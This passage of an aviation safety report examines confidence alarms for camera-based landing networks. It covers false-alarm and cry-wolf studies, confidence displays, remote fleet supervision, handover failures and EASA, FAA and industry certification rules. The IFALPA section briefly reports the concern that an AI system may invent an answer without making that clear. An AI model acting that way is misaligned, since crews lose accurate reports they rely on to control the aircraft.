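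More false alarms can improve performance if they come with fewer misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a tracking task and a cockpit display that warned of other aircraft on a collision course. For twelve pilots, the display produced as many false alarms as misses. For another twelve, it had a lower alarm threshold and produced four false alarms for each miss. The second group was much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic (3.38 versus 1.89 on a standard measure of discrimination), and its tracking error was about 11% smaller. However, its responses were about a second slower in some conditions.

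Wickens and Colcombe cannot fully explain the large improvement, and the groups consisted of different people. Their result is still consistent with Dixon and colleagues' result if the share of false alarms matters. In the simplest version of the low-threshold display, 28% of alerts were false, compared with 44% for the students with the gauge. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems whose alerts are mostly false.

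A landing alarm would probably be such a system. At the earlier example rates of one dangerous error in 10,000 approaches and false alarms on 1% of good ones, a pilot who flew 400 approaches a year would average four false alarms a year and one real error every 25 years. None of these experiments tested events nearly that rare. Yamani calls the drone experiment's error rate of about 30% unrealistically high.

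### Cry wolf in air traffic control

The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to ignore or delay responding to an alarm that is often false. Air traffic control is a good place to look for it, because controllers have worked with imperfect alerts for decades. One of these, the conflict alert, warns that two aircraft may come too close together. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of the conflict alerts at US en route centres were nuisances, as were 91% of the warnings that an aircraft was too low.

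*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar recordings of 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to test whether frequent false alerts lead controllers to ignore real ones. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not miss more real alerts or respond to them later, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often. Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result is evidence against a large one.

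The controllers probably showed no cry-wolf effect because they were not waiting for the alert. Wickens and colleagues found that they often acted before it sounded, because they had already seen the conflict developing on the radar display. A pilot on a clear day can similarly look out of the window to check whether the camera has found the right runway. A pilot in haze, or a remote supervisor who sees only the camera's picture, may have no such check. This result is therefore weak evidence that pilots would keep responding to a confidence alarm they could not check.

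False alerts can also be far more common than in the American data. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers a control system for the upper airspace over part of West Africa. In 11 months, the system produced 315 short-term conflict alerts, and experts judged 313 of them to be false. The full paper, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), warns that if such an alert had the same sound as other alarms, controllers might begin to disregard them all. Designers could reduce that risk in a cockpit by giving the confidence alarm its own sound, but the crew would then have one more sound to recognise.

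### Showing pilots the confidence itself

Another option is to show people the confidence score and let them judge. The best-known test with pilots is McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Their system used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence, updated continually.

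Among these experienced pilots, those who saw the system's confidence change had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. But the comparison group had no warning when confidence was low, so the experiment doesn't show that a continuous display is better than an alarm.

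The icing system's confidence was also unusually informative. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), its advice was right 89% of the time when confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Many pilots rejected all low-confidence advice. That strategy works well on average with such a system, but it rejects correct advice in a quarter of low-confidence cases.

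The 2024 study found no overall benefit from showing confidence. In it, 131 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the system was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). When confidence was lower, these students rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, took longer and reported a heavier workload. Overall, they were no more accurate than students who saw no confidence level.

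Arithmetic may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Suppose that high and low confidence are equally common and that only two answers are possible.

| Strategy | Icing system (89% and 25% right) | Vehicle system (90% and 60% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the advice | 57% right | 75% right |
| Do the opposite when confidence is low | 82% right | 65% right |

Low confidence changed the best answer in the icing task, but in the vehicle task it was only a reason to check the advice more carefully, because the advice was still more likely to be right than wrong. A landing alarm is closer to the vehicle task, because most outputs that trigger it will probably be acceptable. Rejecting them can still be worthwhile, but only because a dangerous error is so much worse than a needless go-around. A pilot who sees only "low confidence" can't know that the alarm is based on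 this reasoning.

Bad confidence scores can remove most of the benefit of advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles, with advice that was right half the time. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when confidence was high for right advice and low for wrong advice, but by only 2 points when this was reversed. They call the first case "calibrated", but they varied something closer to ranking, meaning whether right advice got higher confidence than wrong advice. Logic puzzles are very different from flying, but the result matters for confidence alarms because people were more inclined to accept wrong advice when it came with high confidence.

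Showing how the system reached its answer may help more. In the vehicle study, some displays also showed which factors the system had considered and how it had scored each vehicle. With these displays, students made more accurate decisions, worked faster and reported less workload. A landing display might similarly draw the network's four corners over the camera image, so that a pilot could see at once if one was in the wrong place. But the students' accuracy improved because they accepted more of the good advice, and the fuller displays did not help them reject more of the bad advice.

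Telling people to be careful seems to do little to improve their decisions. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, a system responded to inappropriate trust by telling users to take their time and check the display, but their decisions were no more accurate than those of users who got no such message.

### Binary, graded or continuous?

In the earlier example, the predicted error of a runway corner was normally about one pixel and the limit was four. A *binary alarm* would sound at four pixels. A *graded alarm* might show amber at three and red at four. A *continuous display* would plot the predicted error throughout the approach.

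The advantage of a binary alarm is speed. If the crew have agreed that it always means "go around", nobody has to interpret a number at 200 feet. The drawback is that the alarm sounds the same at 4.1 pixels as at 40, and gives the crew no warning that it is about to go off.

Graded alarms give that notice and should let people save their fastest response for the most serious warnings. Wickens and Colcombe cite two earlier studies with some positive results. In one, by Robert Sorkin and colleagues, graded alarms helped people with the monitored task when their other task was difficult. The vehicle study cites later work by Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey that also found a benefit.

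Graded alarms did not help the student pilots Wickens and Colcombe tested. The alarms added a middle level for traffic expected to pass three or four miles away, close to the three-mile limit. Pilots did not detect conflicts more accurately overall, and in the first experiment their tracking error was about 7% larger than with the binary alarm. In the second, the middle level made detection worse when tracking was hard. The pilots did not benefit even though they had a second task to do, which is when the vehicle study suggests graded information may mainly help. One possible reason is that an amber warning gives a busy person an extra decision to make.

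A continuous display gives the most information and has the strongest result with professional pilots. It could show a predicted error rising from one pixel to three over 20 seconds, giving the crew time to prepare for a go-around. But it takes attention, and a pilot who is looking elsewhere will miss the change. The unit also matters, because few pilots could interpret an error of three pixels, but they could compare a protection level of 20 metres with an alert limit of 25 metres.

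Designers also have to decide whether to tell the pilot what is wrong or what to do about it. In an earlier icing study, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display describing the state of the aircraft, and nine had one that gave commands. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, and those given commands did worst. "Camera position unreliable" therefore seems a safer message than "go around" while the pilot still has time to think, though the command may be worth its risks closer to the ground.

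Based on current evidence, it seems sensible to display the trend in confidence early in the approach and give a single unmistakable alarm near the ground. No study covered here has tested that combination.

### Supervising several aircraft

When one person supervises many aircraft, a new alarm can arrive while they are still handling another. If each aircraft raises alarms at random, once an hour on average, and each alarm takes two minutes to handle, the chance that another arrives during those two minutes is about 12% with five aircraft and about 37% with 15. Real alarms would cluster more than this, since one bank of fog can affect every aircraft near an airport.

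Supervisors may also understand less of what they see as their fleet grows. *FleetScape* (2026) tested a mixed-reality display with pilots who supervised a fleet of inspection drones and handled disruptions to satellite navigation. The pilots answered questions about the mission during pauses in the session. As the fleet grew from 5 to 10 to 15 drones, scores for noticing the facts rose from 0.65 to 0.74 to 0.80, but scores for understanding them fell from 0.85 to 0.71 to 0.58. Individual scores varied widely, so the exact figures are uncertain. The supervisor of a large fleet might know that three aircraft had low confidence without knowing which one needed help first.

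One unreliable aircraft may also affect how people treat the others. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, had people monitor two simulated drones. When one was unreliable, they trusted and used the perfectly reliable one less. If supervisors of real fleets reacted the same way, a dirty camera lens on one aircraft could weaken their response to correct alarms from all the others. Experience may protect against this. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which experienced fighter pilots supervised four drones. An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce their trust in the others.

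### The takeover problem

Haze, glare and heavy rain can make a landing network less certain, and they also make the runway harder for a pilot to see. The pilot or remote supervisor who responds to the alarm therefore tends to take over when landing is hardest. That person may have spent the previous minutes, or the previous hundred flights, watching the system land the aircraft well.

Fog is partly an exception, because it affects a camera most at long range, when there is still time to respond. A lens smear or sudden glare can occur at any height.

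*The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* (2025) simulated such handovers with 20 students, who steered by hand while software handled monitoring, communications and fuel. In each six-minute trial, the researchers switched off one, two or all three of these functions for one to three minutes in total. With more failures, workload rose and trust and performance fell, although some of these measures levelled off. The students had just practised doing everything by hand, so a supervisor taking over after a long, quiet shift might do worse.

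The same paper cites a study in which pilots flew a simulated lunar landing and got better at identifying failures as they encountered more of them. This creates a trade-off, because a more reliable landing system gives its pilots less practice at taking over. Simulator training can supply some of that practice, but pilots in a simulator usually expect a failure.

People can also fail to take over because they trust the system too much. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that such trust can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious errors. When an altimeter failed on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 in 2009, the crew's trust in the automation kept them from discovering the fault until it was too late.

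Pilots sometimes take over without waiting for an alarm. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes crews who did so when they trusted the system less than they felt the situation required. During taxiing, the software accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot would. The engineers saw this as the system working as designed, but an impatient test pilot might still intervene. The researchers inferred the crews' trust after the flights, so this is more a description than a measurement.

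### Air France 447 and the problem of many alerts

The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 shows how badly an abrupt handover can go, though it is only an analogy because no learned component was involved. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the aircraft was cruising over the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The measured speeds disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier.

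The sensors recovered within about a minute. By then, the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft was climbing and losing speed. It stalled and fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never mentioned it. The BEA concluded that surprise at the disconnection was a major factor.

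The disconnection was the correct response to bad data, much as a confidence alarm would be. But the crew lacked clear information about what had failed and what still worked. A landing system that reports only "low confidence" would leave its crew without the same information.

The stall warning also became misleading. Its software treated the measurements as invalid at very low indicated speeds, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. A confidence alarm could fail in a similar way if thick haze left the network with no runway box and therefore no score. The alarm would stop when the camera was least useful, then sound again as the view began to clear.

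Pilots may also face several alarms at once. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had predicted pilots' reactions. Neither crash involved a learned component. In its September 2019 report, the board found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when the flight-control software moved the tail without a command, but the tests did not include a faulty sensor, which could cause this movement and set off several other alerts. In the accidents, the crews faced a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude at the same time, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

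The board recommended that safety assessments consider the combined effect of all the alerts a failure can cause, and that manufacturers show pilots more clearly which problem to deal with first. For a landing camera, this means testing the confidence alarm in the conditions that trigger it, such as heavy rain, when the crew may also be dealing with a windshear warning and a slippery runway.

### What pilots' organisations ask for

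*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (2025) is a joint position paper by IFALPA, the worldwide federation of airline pilots' associations, and the European Cockpit Association. It asks that AI systems present pilots only with options, "never a fixed outcome". Pilots should see how the system selected the options and how much confidence it has in each one. They should choose which option to follow, if any, and start the action themselves. They must also be able to override any automation that takes input from an AI system.

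The organisations' main argument is that as long as pilots are accountable for what happens to the aircraft, they need matching control over it. The organisations also warn that an AI system may stop responding at the limits of its operational design domain, or invent an answer without making that clear. They want trust to match a system's real abilities, and consider it unsafe to promote trust for its own sake.

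The request to display confidence is reasonable, but the experiments suggest that a confidence score is useful only if it is low when the system is wrong. The organisations' demand for transparency would be harder to meet, because they consider "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can trace, unsuitable for use on board, and a neural network that marks runway corners may well be one.

Supporters of automatic fallbacks can answer that a pilot or supervisor may not have enough time to choose a response. At 200 feet, noticing an alarm, comparing options and beginning a go-around could take a pilot much of the 17 seconds left before touchdown. A remote supervisor also has to deal with radio delay and may be busy with another aircraft. An aircraft with nobody on board needs some automatic response in case the radio link fails.

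A good argument for relying on pilots is that an automatic fallback also acts on false alarms. A person who can see the runway might sensibly continue an approach that the software would abandon. In earlier tests of a drone's emergency landing system, the monitor rejected the only good site in some images, a mistake that a person with a clear view might have prevented.

Part of the disagreement disappears if the fallback is a change of sensor. If the software switches from the camera to a working radio beam and tells the crew, the aircraft stays on its path and the pilots can still override the software. An automatic go-around is much harder to reconcile with the position paper, because the software would choose the outcome and start the manoeuvre. A rule based on remaining time might work, with the crew deciding when the aircraft is several kilometres out and the software acting first near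 the ground. But the organisations' wording has the pilot start every action, with no exception for the last few seconds.

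## Are such alarms in use, and what do aviation rules require?

The published accounts discussed here cover flight tests and laboratory prototypes. None describes a certified aircraft that raises an alarm when a learned component's confidence drops. One may exist unreported, because manufacturers, military contractors and drone operators have little reason to publish details of their monitoring software. A flight described as autonomous may not use a learned component for the relevant task.

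### Flight tests and prototypes

In October 2026, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan modified by Reliable Robotics began flying from Albuquerque's main airport. *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the aircraft taxied, took off and landed automatically. The flights are part of a three-year programme that collects data for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and allows some commercial services before certification. Airliners have landed automatically for decades using radio beams and conventional software, so an automatic landing alone does not show that an aircraft uses a learned component.

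In Airbus's ATTOL project, which ended in 2020, an A350 test aircraft taxied, took off and landed automatically with the help of image recognition. A later Airbus-led study by Klushyn and colleagues tested predicted error sizes on recorded images from real landings, so it did not test an alarm in flight.

The US Air Force is testing uncrewed fighters that take direction from the pilot of a crewed one. One of them, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, has fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A made its first fully autonomous flight in the autumn (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). A few weeks before that flight, Air Force officials announced that they intended to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by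 2032.

The YFQ-42A has two separate layers of software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). The flight software, which includes the autopilot, handles basic flying. The mission software, or "AI pilot", directs the flight software and carries out manoeuvres based on a person's general instructions. The magazine does not report how much of the AI pilot is learned or whether it computes a confidence score.

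A better-documented monitor was tested with the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry 200 kilograms for 40 kilometres. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues built it with the manufacturer, Volocopter, and describe it in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024). Engineers write each rule in a formal language, and software translates the rules into a working monitor. In a simple example, the monitor calculates the drone's average altitude over the past minute, every second, and alerts the operator if it exceeds 300. A more complex set of rules works out the phase of flight from several sensor readings, including rotor speed. During a test flight, the monitor ran in the ground station and checked that it could always identify a phase.

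These rules use measured quantities, as a terrain warning does. A confidence score could be another input, with a rule that alerts the operator if the score's average stays low for a second. The team's experience suggests that fitting such a rule into a real aircraft takes considerable work. They tested their monitors on recorded flights, then in simulation, then on the aircraft's own hardware, and finally in the air, though not every monitor reached flight testing. The data format differed at each stage, so they changed only the software that translated data into and out of the monitor, because changing the rules would have meant checking them again.

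DLR has flown its research monitor for learned components on a six-rotor drone, but without connecting it to the autopilot. Similar research monitors for centreline tracking, from NASA and others, have run only in simulation.

### The crash of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off near an airport in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company reviewed the accident with the Air Force and changed the software, and flights had resumed by 21 May. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) traces the fault to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot.

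An alarm on the confidence of a camera network would probably not have helped. If the aircraft had carried a network that marked the runway's edges during take-off, the network could have marked every edge correctly, with justifiably high confidence, while the autopilot used the wrong weight. The alarm's silence would not count as a missed alarm, because the output it monitored was correct.

A check on the aircraft's movement might have had a better chance of catching the error. With a net thrust of 20,000 newtons, an aircraft with a mass of 5,000 kilograms accelerates at 4 metres per second squared. If the autopilot assumes that mass but the true mass is 5,500 kilograms, the aircraft accelerates at only about 3.6. A monitor could detect that difference during the take-off run, while the aircraft can still stop. An error in the centre of gravity is harder to detect on the ground because it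 mainly affects how the nose responds to the controls. General Atomics did not give the size of the miscalculation or the sequence of events in its statement, so it is impossible to tell whether such a check would have saved the aircraft.

The accident also shows that a fallback can be unsafe. The autopilot that failed in April is part of the flight software, which would be an obvious choice to hold the aircraft steady if the AI pilot's confidence dropped during a mission and its manoeuvres were suspended. Even a simpler backup autopilot would have been unsafe if it had used the same wrong figures for weight and balance.

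### EASA's guidance on confidence

EASA's guidance is the most specific official document on confidence scores. The second issue of its concept paper, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with people as a team (Level 2). It sets numbered objectives for the "applicant", the company seeking approval. These seven are directly relevant to a confidence alarm.

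| Objective | What the company should provide |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the learned component's output, based on measurements or a calculated uncertainty |
| EXP-05 | A monitor that checks whether inputs are inside the operational design domain, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | A monitor that checks whether outputs are within the specified limits of performance |
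| EXP-07 | A monitor that checks whether confidence is at the specified level |
| EXP-08 | The results of all three monitors, among the data to be recorded |
| EXP-18 | Training and procedures for handling what the monitors report |
| EXP-19 | Information about unsafe operating conditions, in time for the user to act |

The words "range and distribution" in EXP-05 cover two checks. Suppose the design domain allows any distance up to three nautical miles and any height of the sun, but the training images show a low sun only when the runway is close. An approach under a low sun, three miles from the runway, passes a range check because each value is allowed. A distribution check should flag it because that combination never appeared in training. Unlike the range check, the distribution check can detect some unfamiliar inputs inside the design domain, but it can only use properties that the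 designers chose to measure.

EXP-07 comes closest to requiring a confidence alarm, but the company chooses the level of confidence, and none of the seven objectives limits false or missed alarms or sets a calibration standard for the score. An overconfident network could therefore meet the wording of EXP-04, because it does indicate its confidence. Evidence that the score drops when the output is wrong would have to come from the rest of the safety assessment.

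The guidance is more detailed on how to inform people. EASA wants short explanations when time is critical and allows fuller ones when the workload is low. Before the system does something that affects the flight, such as lowering the landing gear, it should inform the crew to avoid startling them. The explanation can come afterwards when time is critical. This guidance fits the earlier suggestion of a trend display far out and a single alarm near the ground.

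EASA also recognises that a warning about a malfunction will not increase the user's trust, and that users may turn off a system that interacts badly with them. They could do the same to a landing alarm that often sounds needlessly.

The recording objective may be one of the most useful. EASA wants enough data to reconstruct the inputs and outputs around each deviation from expected behaviour, measure how serious it was and follow trends over time. If every approach were recorded, then after landing engineers could compare the camera-based position with an accurate satellite position, count the false and missed alarms, and check whether the images had drifted from those in the training set. For accident investigation, EASA expects an airborne system to store its data in crashworthy memory.

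The concept paper is non-binding guidance, and EASA describes its objectives as neither definitive nor detailed. It can still affect projects, because EASA has already applied its concept papers through *special conditions*, which are requirements written for a particular design that existing rules do not cover. The paper's worked examples include an automatic taxiing system developed with Boeing.

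### Europe's proposed rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA wrote them in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, which include record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and should maintain the current level of safety. Like the 2024 concept paper, it covers Levels 1 and 2 and deals with assurance, human factors and ethics.

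AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes EASA's aim to "help prepare for the future requirements" for AI assistance and teamwork with people. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press analysis, describes the proposed requirements as not tied to any one technology. Such rules usually let designers choose a confidence alarm, a geometric check or another monitor, provided they can show that it works.

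The proposal is a general framework, and a second one is meant to apply it to particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft design. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that it had not appeared by September 2026. The comment period for the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

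In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to more independent systems, classed as Level 3 or "advanced automation". EASA expects these systems to allow operations in which the person responsible is remote or absent. The 2024 issue gave the example of someone on the ground who manages several aircraft and overrides the software only when necessary. A confidence alarm matters more in such an operation because nobody is watching any one aircraft all the time.

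EASA (2026) set out its current position in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system, and it warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough alone. It says authorities should ask how a company has dealt with alerts, overrides and training, and whether the person's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong. They should also ask how the company will detect declining performance and changes in the data once the system is in service. EASA expects near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic".

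The cockpit software shown at EASA's conference that month fits this expectation. FOR-DEC AI, one of ten finalists in a competition, helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says that the pilot makes the decisions. This is close to what the pilots' organisations ask for and very different from an automatic go-around.

### The US approach

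The FAA, by contrast, prefers to apply existing regulations wherever it can. It published its first roadmap for AI safety in 2024. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that the roadmap gives no dates for adopting AI, whereas EASA, in its own roadmap, expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

The FAA's slides on the roadmap (2024) distinguish "learned AI", which is fixed before use, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in use. A landing network with fixed weights is learned AI. It should return the same corners and the same confidence for the same image and settings, so engineers can replay a flight and reproduce an alarm. This makes testing easier but does not make the confidence more accurate. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the roadmap suggests systems that keep learning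 may need new regulations, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification.

The FAA plans to gain experience first where the risk to the public is lower. It expects the highest level of safety from scheduled passenger flights and accepts less from experimental aircraft and drones. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an account of an industry panel, describes this approach as building from concrete cases instead of trying to regulate every possibility in advance. A company that wanted to use a confidence alarm would therefore probably have to agree with the FAA on what evidence its particular design requires.

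That evidence is still hard to define. The FAA acknowledges in *Technical Discipline*, a page about its machine-learning research, that traditional design assurance is not enough for such systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, also reports uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

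### The joint industry standard

Regulators often accept compliance with an industry standard as a way to show that a design meets their rules. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of aviation's technical standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce one for machine learning. The standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, was still a draft in early December 2026.

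The work has taken longer than the committee expected. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists a target of 31 December 2026. The target for a companion report of worked examples has moved from mid-2026 to June 2027.

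The first edition covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and then fixed, which would include the landing networks of Valentin and colleagues. It also limits how severe the effects of a network's failure can be. Aviation standards grade the rigour of development from level A, for parts whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for parts whose failure would not affect safety. The draft goes no higher than level C, for failures with "major" effects, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload. A landing network whose undetected error could by itself cause a crash would need level A, so the standard could not cover it.

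Designers may be able to avoid this limit by adding an independent safeguard. ARP4754, the general standard for developing aircraft systems, allows one part to be at level A and another at level C when a catastrophe would require both to go wrong independently. A learned component could be the level C part if a conventional monitor at level A caught its dangerous errors, much as in ASTM's design for run-time assurance.

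An alarm based on the network's own confidence would have trouble filling that role because it is not independent of the component it checks. The geometric check is only partly independent, so comparison with satellite navigation would suit the role better.

According to the slides, a deployed network as a whole is software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The slides also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted amount of error. Even a qualified network will therefore make some errors, and something is still needed to catch them in flight. The first edition of the standard will not settle how an alarm should reach the crew, because the committee left human factors out of its scope and is preparing a separate report on them.

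### The crew-alerting rule for large aeroplanes

Rule 25.1322 in the European and US certification requirements for large aeroplanes governs cockpit alerts, whatever software produces them. The two versions are nearly the same. Alerts must help the crew identify the problem and decide what to do. They must be easy to notice and understand, even when several sound at once, and must disappear when the condition that caused them ends. The rule sorts alerts into three levels of urgency.

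| Level | What the crew must do | How it might apply to a landing camera |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice at once and respond at once | Guidance becomes unreliable at 200 feet with no backup |
| Caution | Notice at once and respond soon | Guidance becomes unreliable five kilometres out |
| Advisory | Notice, and perhaps respond later | The software has already switched to a working radio beam |

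Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as a light and a sound. Warnings are red, and cautions are amber or yellow. A confidence alarm might need to be a warning at one height and a caution at another, even if the confidence score were the same.

The rule requires designers to minimise the effects of both false and nuisance alerts. The FAA's advisory circular on the rule, AC 25.1322-1, defines a *false alert* as one caused by a failure of the alerting system, including its sensors. A *nuisance alert* is one that is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances, although the system is working as designed. If a memory fault freezes the confidence score at a low value, the resulting alarm is a false alert. If haze raises the predicted error to six pixels but the corners are still in the right places, the alarm is arguably a nuisance alert. Most of what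 researchers count as false alarms would be nuisance alerts under these definitions.

Whether that alarm in haze is a nuisance depends on what the alert means. If it means that the runway position is wrong, it would be mistaken about 99 times in 100 at the example rates used earlier. If it means that the system can no longer guarantee the position, it can be correct every time. Satellite receivers already warn of a loss of integrity when they cannot bound the error tightly enough, even though the position may be accurate. A camera system could do the same by comparing a protection level with an alert limit.

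Even a carefully worded alert can lead a crew to go around because the system cannot guarantee the aircraft's position, when the true position did not require it. The rule also requires designers to prevent unnecessary alerts, but it sets no numerical limit on them. According to the advisory circular, false and nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload and reduce their confidence in the system, which can affect how they respond to a real alert. The designers of a confidence alarm would need to show that its benefits justify those effects, probably by testing pilots in simulators as well as measuring error rates.

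The requirement to remove an alert when its cause ends is hard to apply to a score that changes 30 times a second. If the alarm sounds when the predicted error is above four pixels and clears when it is below four, an error that wavers between 3.9 and 4.1 will switch the alarm on and off repeatedly. Designers can prevent this by clearing the alarm only after the predicted error has stayed below a lower level, such as three pixels, for a second or two.

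If the alerting system fails and distracts the crew, they must be able to silence its attention-getting signals. The control for this must not be so easy to reach that a pilot could use it by reflex, and the cockpit must clearly show when an alert has been silenced. Designers can also block an alert during phases of flight when it would serve no purpose. For example, the camera alarm could stay silent when the crew are landing by eye and nothing on board is using the camera's position estimate.

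A related rule, 25.1302, requires a cockpit design that helps crews avoid errors and manage those they make. EASA considers it a valid starting point for Level 1 systems and sees no need for extra human factors guidance for the simplest ones. Both rules assume a crew on board a large aeroplane. The Caravan belongs to a class of smaller aeroplanes with its own requirements, and a remote supervisor of several aircraft has no cockpit. EASA's guidance for that supervisor is in the third issue of the concept paper, which was still a proposal in September 2026.
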